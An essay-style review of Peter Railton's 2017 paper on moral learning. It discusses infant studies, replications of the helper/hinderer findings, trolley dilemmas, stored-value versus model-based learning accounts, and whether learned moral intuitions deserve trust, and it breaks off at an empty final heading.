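# Peter Railton's "Moral Learning: Conceptual foundations and normative relevance" (Cognition, 2017)

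## What the paper argues and its evidence from children

Peter Railton's *Moral Learning* (2017) claims that people acquire moral understanding from experience, through the same general-purpose learning that teaches them about causes, places and other minds. Railton calls this moral learning. His field is moral psychology, the study of how people think, feel and act on moral questions. He taught philosophy at the University of Michigan from 1979 until May 2025, and the university's *Report of Faculty Retirement* (2025) lists "Moral Realism" (1986) as one of his two most famous articles. *Moral Learning* appeared online, open access, in September 2016 and was published in a special issue of *Cognition* on moral learning (volume 167, pages 172 to 190). In the introduction to that issue, *Moral Learning: Psychological and Philosophical Perspectives*, Cushman, Kumar and Railton (2017) observe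 that fifteen years of work on the mechanisms of moral judgement had overshadowed the question of how people learn them. They add that learning in the moral domain sometimes involves specialised cognitive systems, whereas Railton's own paper relies much more on general-purpose learning.

Railton's thesis has two rivals. One holds that children are born with moral knowledge, or with a moral module, a supposed inborn mental system dedicated to moral judgement. The other holds that children absorb their community's norms through instruction, reward and punishment. Railton allows that both could contribute something, but he argues that neither could begin to work unless the child could already recognise harm, help, intention and accident in events. He also argues that a child who can do this, and who cares what happens to others, has already begun to learn morality. In an abstract for Utrecht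 University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), he describes the proposal as viewing moral cognition more in the way we view cognition generally. An important consequence for him is that, if moral understanding comes from experience, a person can come to understand morality better than the community that raised them, and a society can change its moral views within a lifetime.

### Recognising moral learning without a moral theory

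Nobody can learn that Paris is in Spain, because "learn" implies getting something right. A theory of moral learning therefore seems to need a prior account of which moral views are correct, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Railton avoids this problem by looking for criteria that rival moral theories share, much as scientists who disagree about a hypothesis still share standards for arguing about it.

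Railton gives six criteria for moral judgement. It is impartial, correcting for the judge's own interests and loyalties. It is general. It is consistent, treating like cases alike. It does not depend on special authority, so "because the headmaster says so" is not a moral ground. It guides thought and action, and not merely as a means to something else the person wants. These five criteria also hold, more or less, for scientific inquiry. The sixth, a direct concern with harm and benefit to whoever an act affects, sets morality apart. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue theorists can all accept it because it allows other considerations to count too.

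The list is less neutral than it looks, because some moral outlooks treat obedience to God or to elders as a moral reason in itself. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, sorts documented moral beliefs into a handful of domains, and aversion to harm is only one of them. Railton's criteria cover a large and central part of what people call morality. His evidence from children concerns that part and does little to explain how anyone comes to feel that a food is unclean.

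### Why an inborn rule would not be enough

The philosophical frame comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*. We sense particular, actual and fleeting events, such as one ball hitting another or a child crying after a push. From these we form general beliefs that also cover events that have not happened, for example that balls move when something strikes them and that pushing people hurts them. Hume asked how we get from sensations to such beliefs, since logic alone is not enough, and whether we are justified in doing so.

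Railton gives two reasons why inborn ideas don't solve the problem. First, an inborn rule might be false, since being innate does not make it valid. Second, the infant would still have to work out how to apply it. An infant born with the rule "do not harm" must work out which of the noises and movements in the room are cases of harming. If that takes a further inborn rule, the infant needs another rule to apply that one, and so on without end. Railton makes the same argument against a language module. Before using a built-in grammar, the infant would have to divide a stream of sound into units and recognise some of it as addressed to somebody, on evidence just as thin as the evidence that made the module seem necessary.

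Hume's own solution was that the mind projects patterns it has met onto new cases by default, then refines its expectations as they succeed or fail. Sympathy plays a similar role for value, because it gives us some experience of what a situation is like for another person.

The regress argument is weaker against a determined nativist than it seems. Evolution could have supplied both the rule and the ability to recognise when it applies, using simple cues, just as a duckling follows its mother without consulting a definition of "mother". A regress threatens only if every act of recognition needs another rule. Railton's learner also starts with unlearned dispositions, and he says that the answer to "nature or nurture?" is always "both". The remaining question is how much specifically moral content must be in place before learning begins.

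### Learning from error

The modern heirs of Hume's projecting mind are reinforcement learning and Bayesian updating. Railton describes them in words only, but the standard formulas show what he is relying on. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the learner keeps a number V, the value it expects from something, and after each outcome r corrects it:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. The learning rate α sets how much of the error is added to the next expectation. If α is 0.2, V starts at 0 and the outcome is always 1, the first error is 1 and V rises to 0.2. The next error is 0.8 and V rises to 0.36, then to 0.488, then to 0.590. Larger errors produce larger corrections, so the corrections shrink as V approaches 1. If the reward then fails to appear, the error is −0.590 and V drops to 0.472.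 Railton cites evidence that error signals of this sort in the brain track food, money and the trustworthiness of other people, which suggests a system broad enough to handle moral considerations.

Bayesian updating starts from a prior, which is what a learner assumes before seeing any evidence. For example, a Beta(3, 1) distribution can represent an infant's initial trust that an adult will act reliably. Its mean is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, roughly as if the infant had already seen three reliable acts and one misleading one. Each new misleading act adds one to the second number, so the first three lower the mean to 0.6, 0.5 and about 0.43. After a fourth, the distribution is Beta(3, 5) and the infant has become wary, with a mean of 3/8, or 0.375.

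In Railton's account, infants have to begin by trusting their senses, their memory and the adults around them, because otherwise they could never collect the evidence to test any of these. In the first three years, they need more evidence to judge an adult bad than to judge one good. Between three and four, they use what they have seen of an adult's accuracy and goodwill to decide whether to believe that adult about a new word or an unfamiliar food. As they get older, they become more willing to believe a reliable stranger over a familiar caregiver who has been less reliable.

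There is good evidence that infants learn from statistics. At 8 months they use the probability that one syllable follows another to find words in continuous speech, and at 12 months their looking times at complex moving displays come close to what an ideal Bayesian observer would predict.

The arithmetic also shows how a nativist could accept all of Railton's learning theory and put inborn morality into the priors. A prior of Beta(30, 10) has the same mean, 0.75, but the same four misleading acts lower it only to about 0.68. The updating rule is unchanged, but the evidence shifts this prior much less. As the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) points out in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, general-purpose learning may only fill in local details on an inherited moral template.

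### From the rat's map to the social world

A learner can't tell from a single stored number why an outcome is good, a limitation that becomes important for trolley dilemmas. Railton therefore needs a learner that builds a causal-evaluative model, his term for a learned inner representation of how things and people behave and how good or bad the outcomes are. His best-documented example of an animal that builds such inner models is a rat in a maze.

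As a rat explores, its brain forms a map of the place. Part of this map is non-perspectival, meaning that it represents the layout independently of the rat's position. During rest, activity runs through the map again, including in directions the rat never travelled, and begins to assemble short cuts the rat has never taken. When the rat is awake and nearing a fork, activity spreads briefly ahead down each arm. If the rat has chosen an arm and the food tray does not click, activity can spread down the other arm, and the rat turns round. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys provide evidence of evaluation, showing separate signals for risk and reward that combine when the monkey chooses.

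Railton then asks whether people map social life in the same way. An infant depends on others for nearly everything, so it needs to predict their behaviour, which is easier to do from their states of mind than from its own. It also benefits from knowing which adults play favourites, even when it is the favourite, because favourites change. On this argument, a learner who wanted only to predict people would end up with a model that corrects for the learner's own standpoint, generalises, and represents harms as the sufferer feels them.

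The rat recordings show that a mammal's brain can, without instruction, build a map that goes beyond anything the animal has experienced. Railton extends this to social life by analogy, and he treats the extension as a hypothesis that needs direct evidence from infants. The word "impartial" also changes meaning in the extension. A map is impartial among places if it leaves out the viewer's own position. A model of other people can be impartial in this sense without making anyone care about them, since a con artist also needs a detailed model of this kind, covering what people feel and whom they trust, to rob them. Prediction therefore explains why a child would represent another's pain, but not why the child would mind it.

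Railton draws on evidence about empathy. By 9 or 10 months, infants who encounter another's distress begin to shift their attention from their own upset to the person suffering. Adults show a distress-like response within 60 to 400 milliseconds of seeing someone in pain, and responses associated with taking the other's perspective follow at about 330 to 420 milliseconds. This order bears on whether people help only to quiet their own discomfort, which would make their helping self-centred. Kant dismissed sympathy on roughly those grounds, whereas Hume argued that relieving someone's suffering pleases us only because we already wanted it to stop. The timing data fit Hume's view but don't prove it. Railton adds that people with psychopathic traits learn poorly from painful outcomes, which harms them as well as others, so psychopathy may be partly a learning disorder.

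### The helper and the hinderer

The earliest evidence that infants care what happens between other parties comes from puppet shows. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of 6 and 10 months a shape with googly eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up in some scenes, and a hinderer pushed it down in others. When offered both characters, most infants reached for the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. Railton cites later work from the same group in which 8-month-olds preferred a puppet that hindered a hinderer, which would be hard to explain as a simple liking for helpful movements.

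Researchers have challenged the finding that infants prefer helpers in several ways. Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push and collided with the hinderer on the way down, so infants might have liked the character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this explanation against social evaluation and found that the preference depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal. But when Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with 14- to 16-month-olds and detailed advice from Hamlin, only 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. Heyes cites a count in which only 37% of experiments by other researchers had found the effect.

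The largest test comes from the ManyBabies consortium, which runs one protocol in many laboratories. Lucca and colleagues (2025), including Hamlin, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, and included 567 of them in the analysis. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of infants chose the character that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. The study excluded many infants and tested only one scene, but for that scene it is far better evidence than the original.

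The preference for helpers may hold up better in scenes other than the hill study. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, ran three online experiments with 141 infants in which one puppet returned a dropped ball and another took it away. The infants looked more at the helper when the puppets behaved consistently, but showed no preference when each puppet acted out of character once and then behaved consistently four times. Woo and colleagues also report that meta-analyses which include failed replications still find an overall preference for helpful characters. These averages combine many procedures and are skewed by any tendency of journals to favour positive results, so they cannot show that the hill study's finding was sound. The result with inconsistent puppets is also awkward for Railton, because a causal-evaluative model ought to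 handle mixed evidence about a person.

Even if infants reliably prefer helpers, that preference may not be moral. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* develops the idea that infants who watch one character help another learn who cares about whom. They would still be representing social life non-perspectivally, as Railton wants, but they would not be judging whether anyone is good.

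### Older children

Railton says that infants of 12 to 16 months try to find out why someone is upset and begin to help without reward or encouragement. In an experiment he cites by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 18-month-olds watched an adult drop something out of reach or struggle to open a cupboard with full hands, and many went to help. *Altruistic helping in hungry human infants* reports that 19-month-olds gave fruit to a stranger even when they were hungry, and some gave away all of it. Infants with siblings helped more, as did infants from Asian or Hispanic backgrounds. Experience therefore seems to shape how much infants help, though this correlation cannot show that experience creates their willingness to help.

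Between the ages of three and four, children grasp that some rules are moral and others merely conventional. Researchers following Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana describe a misdeed and ask children whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Children tend to say that hitting would still be wrong, but that breaking a rule about where to sit would not. They rate the moral breach as more serious and explain it by the harm done. These judgments closely match Railton's criteria, in particular independence of authority, and they appear across a range of cultures. Railton thinks it unlikely that most parents have deliberately trained their children to distinguish what morality requires from what the adults in charge require.

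A few children raised in meat-eating families refuse meat from about the age of six, and they mention the suffering of animals more often than children from vegetarian families do. Railton emphasizes these "independent vegetarians", who act on the interests of creatures outside their group, against the example of their families. But they are few and self-selected, and a child who defies the family has more need of a stated reason than one who doesn't. They could also have got the idea from a picture book or a friend at school. The case shows that children can depart from the norms of their household, but not how often they do so unaided.

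Railton's claim that moral evaluation begins in the first year, before an infant can do much for anyone, rests on the puppet studies. Without them, he still has selective trust, concern for the distressed, early helping, and the grasp of moral rules at three or four. A learning theory is compatible with a later start, which would even help it in one respect, since early onset was the nativist's best argument. But a later start would also give adults more time to pass on their own morality, and that would strengthen a rival account that Railton has done less to answer.

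### Inborn foundations, or inherited culture?

Nativists can hold that the capacity for moral judgement and some limits on its content are inborn without claiming that babies are born with a moral code. On the analogy with Chomsky's theory of language, each culture selects among the moralities those limits allow. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, fairly summarises the evidence for a related view about norms in general: every known society has them, children enforce them early and with little teaching, and people follow them even when nobody is watching and they have nothing to gain. The most striking recent result, according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*, is that five-day-old infants can tell helping from hindering and prefer to watch helping. They showed this preference only when the figures in the videos interacted socially, which makes a mere taste for certain movements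 a less likely explanation. Infants that young have had very little time to learn about people, so if the finding holds up, Railton's learner begins with a prior that already favours helping, and he would have to explain why that prior is not a small piece of inborn morality. However, looking longer at helping is weak evidence that the infants approve of it.

Heyes regards early appearance as weak evidence of innateness because infants learn so fast. Newborns cry when they hear crying, which looks like inborn empathy, but they cry more at recordings of their own cries than at another baby's. This would be expected if they had linked the sound of their own crying with feeling bad.

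Heyes's more important point for Railton is the distinction between learning about other people and learning from them. A child learns to recognise faces by looking at people, whether or not those people are good at recognising faces themselves. But to learn to read aloud, the child needs someone who can already read to pass on the skill. Railton mostly writes as though moral learning were the first kind, in which the child watches who gets hurt and builds a model. Heyes suspects that a good deal of it is the second kind, and that it doesn't require lessons. A parent who gasps at a slap but only sighs at a spilled drink marks the difference between a moral offence and a minor one without meaning to teach anything. In one study Heyes cites, parents talking through a picture book with their four-year-olds were equally likely to say that children should help members of their own group and outsiders,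 but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining help for their own group.

Railton rules out socialisation as the source of children's distinction between moral and conventional rules, largely because parents do not explicitly reward it. But if adults also convey norms through reactions such as gasps, the absence of explicit reward proves very little. His account can partly accommodate this objection, because a child who treats a gasp as evidence is still learning by general-purpose means. However, such a child is partly learning the moral views of nearby adults, so the independence from community norms that Railton wants would depend on how much the child can also learn by watching what actually hurts people.

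## What explains judgements about trolley dilemmas

Railton applies his account to trolley dilemmas. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson originated these thought experiments, which psychologists now use to study moral judgement. In both of the cases here, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In Switch, you can push a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In Footbridge, you are on a bridge beside a very large man, and the only way to save the five is to push him onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. Most people would push the lever but not the man. In Railton's introductory ethics classes, 85% said yes to Switch (n = 45) and 41% said yes to Footbridge (n = 44).

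People often defend the difference by saying that pushing uses the man as a means, whereas the worker on the side track dies as a side effect of saving the others. Loop is a problem for this principle. In Loop, the side track curves back to the main line just before the five, and on it stands a large worker whose body would stop the trolley. He is as much a means as the man on the bridge, yet 90% of Railton's students would send the trolley towards him (n = 41). Most people cannot say why they treat Loop and Footbridge differently, but they keep their verdicts.

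### A stored aversion to violence

The psychologist Joshua Greene first explained the pattern using brain imaging published in 2001. In his account, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a fast emotional response that overrides slower reasoning about the number of lives. The thought of pushing a lever sets off no such response, so people judge Switch and Loop by that slower reasoning.

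In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently proposed instead that these judgements result from competition between two kinds of learning. Model-free learning stores one value for each action in a situation, without representing what the action leads to. Model-based learning represents what actions lead to and evaluates each action by its predicted outcomes.

Railton illustrates the difference with the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs. He always flips it, and the light has always come on, so flipping the switch has acquired a high stored value. One day he goes down to replace a burned-out bulb and flips the switch anyway. Suppose that the light is worth 1, the stored value has also reached 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. Under the prediction-error rule, each failed flip removes a fifth of the remaining value, so it falls to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, and is still about 0.11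 after ten flips. His model-based estimate drops to 0 as soon as he knows that the bulb is dead.

On this account, pushing the man feels worse than flipping the switch, though both kill one person and save five. A lifetime of seeing people get hurt, and seeing those who hurt them get into trouble, has given violent shoving a strongly negative stored value. Model-based evaluation can immediately use the dilemma's stipulation that this shove will save five people, but the stored value doesn't change, so the act still feels wrong. Pulling a lever has no such history, which explains why people tend to accept it in Loop as well as Switch. The account also explains why people struggle to justify their verdicts, since a stored value contains no reasons.

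The best direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform harmless acts that looked violent, such as hammering a trouser leg that contained only a plastic pipe, or firing a heavy fake gun at the experimenter's face. People were averse to these acts even though they knew that nobody would get hurt. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, adds that the aversion in Footbridge responds to harm that is active, intended and inflicted with one's own muscles, which is close to a definition of violence. Children everywhere learn that violence turns out badly, so the account can explain why people in many cultures separate Switch from Footbridge although nobody seems to teach them to. Greene had earlier suggested that evolution gave us a dedicated response to such harm. He now thinks that the response is mostly learned and that any genetic influence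 probably acts on general-purpose systems.

### Judging the person who pushes

Railton finds this explanation highly promising but offers a rival, much of which he presents as speculation. He suggests that people who hear a dilemma quickly simulate the scene from several points of view, imagining what the act would feel like, how it would look to others, and how they would explain it afterwards. The simulation draws on their causal-evaluative model, which covers people and their motives as well as actions. Bystanders in Switch might well shout "Quick—throw the switch!", but it is hard to imagine bystanders shouting for someone to throw the man. Most people would feel strong resistance to pushing him, so someone who could do it willingly probably lacks some of the normal reluctance to harm others. On this view, the sense that pushing is wrong comes partly from an inference about what sort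 of person would push.

If Railton is right, verdicts should not depend on muscular force as such. People should approve of some lethal shoves and reject some killings that involve no force. He wrote new cases to test both predictions.

In the Bus dilemma, terrorists have been bombing crowded buses. You are getting off one, next to a large man, when a bomber rushes at the closing doors. If you push the man into the bomber, the bomb will kill both of them on the pavement. You will fall back into the bus, and its doors will protect everyone inside. If you get off without pushing him, you and the man will be safe, but the bomb will kill five passengers and the bomber.

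Beckon and Wave are again trolley dilemmas. In Beckon, a large man is standing across the track from you and cannot see the trolley coming. If you beckon to him, he will step forward, and his body will stop the trolley. In Wave, you can wave the five workers off the track, but another worker will also see you wave, step onto the track and die.

Railton also asked his students whether they would trust a roommate or friend more, less or the same after learning that the person had done each of these things. He then asked which potential victims had seemed closest as the students imagined the scene.

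| Case | Should do it | Would trust the person more / the same / less | Who seemed closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% (n = 45) | 26% / 56% / 18% (n = 39) | All six equally, 59% (n = 31) |
| Footbridge | 41% (n = 44) | 0% / 21% / 78% (n = 33) | The one, 58% (n = 31) |
| Wave | 87% (n = 38) | 20% / 68% / 13% (n = 40) | All six equally, 59% (n = 32) |
| Beckon | 42% (n = 38) | 0% / 21% / 79% (n = 42) | The one, 65% (n = 31) |
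| Bus | 70% (n = 42) | 41% / 39% / 20% (n = 44) | The five, 53% (n = 30) |

The answers fit Railton's prediction well. Most students approved of the shove in Bus, and they responded to Beckon almost as they did to Footbridge, although Beckon involves no contact. Railton thinks the man in Beckon seems close, despite the distance, because the plan depends on him understanding and trusting your gesture. In Bus, you start among the people under threat, so pushing can feel like a desperate form of group self-defence.

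The students' answers about trust didn't just repeat their verdicts. About four in ten students thought they should push in Footbridge, but nobody trusted the pusher more. If the students who answered the trust question were typical of the class, roughly half of those in favour of pushing must have trusted the pusher less.

### How much the polls can bear

Railton calls his method "far from any approved experimental protocol". The students had 10 to 30 seconds to answer on handheld remotes, then saw the results as a bar graph before answering further questions. Several cases could come up in one session, which might have encouraged consistent answers. Only about a quarter of the students were women, and the teacher who wrote the cases also acted out the gestures. Railton reports that the pattern has been stable from year to year, but his method had these features every year.

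The 58% who said no to Beckon were 22 of 38 students. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in ten, so the poll does not show that most people reject beckoning. The gap of 45 percentage points between Beckon and Wave is much more secure, with a rough 95% interval of 26 to 64. Footbridge's 59% is no more reliable than Beckon's on its own, but unlike Beckon's, it is supported by other samples. In Everett, Pizarro and Crockett's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016), just over 70% of participants rejected pushing in each of three online samples.

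Even a reliable gap between Beckon and Wave would not settle much. The man's death is a means in Beckon and a side effect in Wave, so the principle that failed on Loop handles this pair correctly. A defender of stored values can also point out that these values belong to actions in situations, so luring someone into danger could have a bad stored value of its own, even if the arm moves much as it does in a friendly wave. But to recognise a gesture as a lure, you already need a model of what the other person will take it to mean and what will happen next.

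Greene replies to Bus in a footnote, suggesting that the push may well trigger the same negative response as in Footbridge, but that the context makes the response easy to override or defuse. He says he would feel better about letting the man fall into the bomber than about pushing him. A poll of verdicts can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure how bad people felt about saying yes. Bus differs from Footbridge in many other ways, as Railton admits, including the presence of an attacker. The imaginative closeness of the five may come directly from the wording, which puts the reader on the bus with them.

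### Whom people trust, and whether they should

Controlled experiments confirm that people trust those who endorse pushing less than those who reject it, at least in Footbridge. Everett and colleagues used a trust game, in which an investor can send money to a partner, the experimenters multiply it, and the partner decides how much to return. In the version with real money, participants sent 59% of their stake to a partner who had rejected pushing and 40% to one who had endorsed it. A 2017 replication by Bostyn and Roets also found more trust in those who rejected pushing, and FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists it as successful.

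Everett and colleagues then replaced the push with a switch that opens a trapdoor under the man. Participants still trusted the person who refused more, though the difference shrank to 67% against 56%. This supports Railton, because the distrust does not depend on a shove. Participants also judged someone who endorsed pushing less harshly if that person had found the decision very difficult, as one would expect if they were looking for signs of a normal reluctance to harm.

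Later work makes the pattern look less general. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, analysed trust decisions by 930 people about 32 versions of one dilemma, in which venting gas away from hospital patients would harm a soldier. Participants mostly placed more trust in partners who agreed with them. On a five-point scale, those who favoured the sacrifice gave about 1.2 points more to partners who also favoured it, and those who opposed it gave partners who favoured it about 0.8 points less. Their pilot data on Footbridge showed the same interaction. In Everett and colleagues' first studies, by contrast, participants who would push mostly showed no preference.

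In some versions of the hospital dilemma, the alarm prompts the unsuspecting soldier to turn on the ventilation himself, which brings the gas into his own room. This exploits the victim's own action, much as beckoning does, but it made no detectable difference to trust. Based on Railton's explanation of Beckon, one would expect more distrust in these versions, although an alarm is less personal than a face-to-face gesture.

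Railton also needs the inference about character to be roughly accurate, and he believes it is. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be…*, tested this with very small sums of real money. Investors trusted people who refused to open the trapdoor more than people who would open it, yet the two groups returned nearly the same share of the money, 33.2% and 34.4%. When participants could give money away, observers expected 30% from those who refused and 24% from the others. They actually gave 22% and 24%, again with no reliable difference. In pilot work on the ordinary trolley problem, refusing to divert the trolley did not affect expected trustworthiness. Railton would predict this contrast between the two dilemmas, but the extra trust in people who refuse to open the trapdoor seems misplaced, at least between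 anonymous strangers with 20 cents at stake.

Railton's own evidence for accuracy comes from personality tests. Several studies he cites found that people who are more willing to push score higher on psychopathy scales, and others that they have less empathy or less aversion to harm. One study found that people endorsed pushing more often as their blood alcohol rose.

These correlations can hold even if most people who endorse pushing are not callous. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people are unusually callous, and that 80% of them would endorse pushing, compared with 39% of everyone else. About 41% of people would then endorse pushing, as in Railton's class. Learning that someone was among them would raise the probability that the person was callous from 5% to about 10%. The students would be right to trust that person slightly less, but about 90% of those who endorsed pushing would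 not be unusually callous.

The decision to push carries some information about a person's reluctance to harm, as Railton claims, but little about how much the person cares about strangers. Researchers often call this decision "utilitarian", after the view that we should always do what produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to separate two parts of this outlook: a willingness to harm some people for the greater good and an impartial concern for everyone's welfare. In the general public the two were independent. Willingness to harm was associated with mild psychopathic traits and lower empathic concern, whereas impartial concern was associated with higher empathic concern. The two were closely linked only in a sample of moral philosophers. A later review,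 *Beyond Trolleyology*, notes that answers to sacrificial dilemmas track the first part but have no reliable link to the second.

### Why the intuition lasts

Railton's main objection to the stored-value account is that the intuition against pushing the man lasts too long. He would stop reaching for a light switch after a few weeks with a dead bulb, but philosophers and psychologists who have thought about trolleys for years still feel that pushing the man is worse than pushing the lever. He argues that a real difference between the cases, represented in people's underlying models, would better explain this.

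Each trip to the cellar ends in darkness, which lowers the stored value of trying the bulb, whereas thinking about Footbridge produces no outcome and so no prediction error. Meanwhile, everyday life continues to confirm that shoving people hurts them. The stored-value account therefore also predicts that the intuition will last. Railton could reply that imagined outcomes train stored values too, much as a resting rat goes on learning about its maze. But anyone who imagines the five survivors also imagines the man's death, and it isn't obvious which would have the greater effect.

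Moral responses can change quickly when feedback is available. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), participants learned new, deliberately arbitrary moral rules from feedback within 30 trials. Even without real outcomes, verdicts on Footbridge may be less fixed than the argument suggests. By the end of one term, 56% of Railton's students said they should push (n = 54), compared with 41% in the earlier poll, though chance could produce this difference in groups of this size. If the difference was real, arguments had changed what the students concluded. But Railton's objection is about how pushing feels, and he did not ask whether it had also begun to feel better.

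In a further reply, also in a footnote, Greene accepts that some moral intuitions may come from unconscious models, just as a rat finds its way by a map without reasoning, but he argues that such models can be as inflexible as habits. If the grammar of English changed overnight, the new sentences would still sound wrong even to people who knew about the change. Similarly, an unconscious moral model might be unaffected by the stipulation that pushing will save five lives. The persistence of the intuition that pushing is wrong would then not favour either account.

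A better test is to show people how their decisions turn out and see whether their later decisions change. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments of this kind, with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other, and saw the outcome after each decision. For one group, the cost–benefit option always turned out well. In the first experiment, the share of this group choosing it rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the thirteenth. For the other group, following the rule always turned out well, and cost–benefit choices fell from 56% to 44%.

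Maier and colleagues then compared computer models of how participants had learned. In all three experiments they modelled, model-based learning best described an estimated four-fifths or more of each group. Here, model-based learning meant estimating how likely each kind of choice was to turn out well. In the second experiment, they also asked how participants felt about harmless acts that looked violent, such as shooting a prop gun. The two groups did not differ reliably, so people's decisions had changed without any detectable change in this aversion. Greene would expect this, since he holds that people can override the horror of pushing but can't make it disappear.

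The modelling is weaker evidence against Cushman and Crockett than it might seem. It covers what people learned over 13 choices, but not where the aversions they already had came from. The models also distinguished only between acting and not acting, so none contained a stored value for pushing someone. And a model of which choices turn out well is much simpler than the simulation of motives and onlookers that Railton proposes.

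Other recent findings also fit poorly with an account that relies on a single stored value. In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) had people learn to choose between money for themselves and shocks for someone else. A model that kept separate expectations for the money and the shocks described their choices better than one that combined past results into one value. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* (2026) reports that studies have found only small and inconsistent links between relying on intuition and following moral rules, although the stored-value account closely links the two. But none of this work measured what happens when someone imagines pushing a man to his death, which is where the case for a stored aversion is strongest.

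## Whether learned moral intuitions deserve trust

People could be wrong to refuse to push the man, whichever kind of learning makes them recoil from it. An intuition is a judgement that arrives without conscious reasoning. It can have great psychological force without having normative authority, which means giving us good reason to believe or act. Railton thinks learned intuitions have some of this authority, though less than his optimism about learning might suggest.

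Railton compares moral intuition to a native speaker's sense that a sentence is odd. The speaker may be unable to say what is wrong with the sentence, but the feeling sums up a great deal of information about the language. Similarly, the feeling that an act is wrong can sum up what a person's causal-evaluative model has learned over many years, so it deserves some weight even if the person can't defend it. But the model is only as good as the experience behind it, so Railton calls our implicit moral understanding "hostage to the quality of one's learning environment".

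Suppose 80% of a neighbouring group's dealings with outsiders are honest, but a child hears about 90% of the dishonest ones and only 25% of the honest ones. Out of every 100 dealings, the child hears of 20 honest ones and 18 dishonest ones, and concludes that the neighbours are honest about 53% of the time. The child has made no mistake in reasoning, and more stories selected the same way will only increase its confidence in the wrong figure. A learner who knew how the stories had been selected could correct for it, and Railton cites evidence that by 15 months infants pay attention to how a sample was drawn. But people rarely know how the gossip or news they hear was selected. Railton's remedy is for people to discuss their intuitions and where they came from, so that each can draw on experience the others lack, though this works less well among people who have all heard the same stories.

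### From a bad character to a wrong act

Railton defends the sense that people's reluctance to push the man involves more than unthinking habit, even among those who have decided that they should push. He does not go as far as claiming that refusing to push is correct. After reporting that a small majority of his students favoured pushing by the end of term, he adds, "From this we cannot conclude that they are right."

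Railton starts from the claim that someone willing to push a person off the bridge is probably more callous than most people. Many virtue theorists judge an act by asking how a virtuous person would see the situation and whether she would be moved to act. If she would not push, that counts against pushing. Railton finds a related idea in the utilitarian tradition, where John Stuart Mill gave a central place to cultivating moral sentiments and fellow feeling. Friendship, family life and mutual respect depend on people's attitudes as well as their acts. The attitudes that would be best for everyone might therefore include a strong resistance to pushing people off bridges.

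A utilitarian can accept all of this and still think pushing is right. It may be best for people to feel bound by their promises, even though they should occasionally break one. Similarly, the best attitudes to have might lead to the wrong act in a rare case like Footbridge. Railton accepts that a willing pusher's undesirable character need not be a decisive reason to let five people die. A virtue theorist could resist the argument too, because a virtuous person might push the man, though anguished about it. Her reluctance would show that she was not callous, but it would not settle what she should do. If we call the pusher callous only because we already think pushing is wrong, the argument is circular.

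### From "is" to "ought"

Railton's six criteria for moral judgement are meant to respect Hume's distinction between claims about what is the case and claims about what ought to be, by describing moral thinking without endorsing any one moral theory. Two of the criteria, generality and independence of authority, have good support as description. Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, argues from research on moral and conventional rules that people think of moral wrongs as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. Kumar's list does not include impartiality or concern with harm.

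Much of the moral content of Railton's test comes from two of its criteria, impartiality and concern about harm. The followers of a rigid caste code could regard it as serious, general and objectively true, whatever any authority said. The code would still fail the test because it is partial and disregards harm to people at the bottom. Most of us would agree that these are defects, but that is itself a moral judgement. Railton's account could therefore show that people learn to judge harm impartially. To conclude that they have learned what is right, he needs the further premise that impartial concern about harm is at least part of the right standard. Many moral theories share this modest premise, but the learning data do not establish it.

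Railton also gives a more general answer, taken from Hume. Our beliefs about causes go beyond our evidence too, and if we could not trust the mind's default ways of extending experience to new cases, we could not trust reasoning either. Moral beliefs might then be no less trustworthy than causal ones. But experience may not correct moral mistakes as it corrects causal ones. An engineer who wrongly believes that a bridge will bear a lorry learns of the mistake when the bridge collapses, while a slaveholder who believes that slavery is acceptable may never meet an event that surprises him. The suffering of the people he enslaves could correct him, but only if he treats it as a reason to change his mind.

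### Incest and Russian roulette

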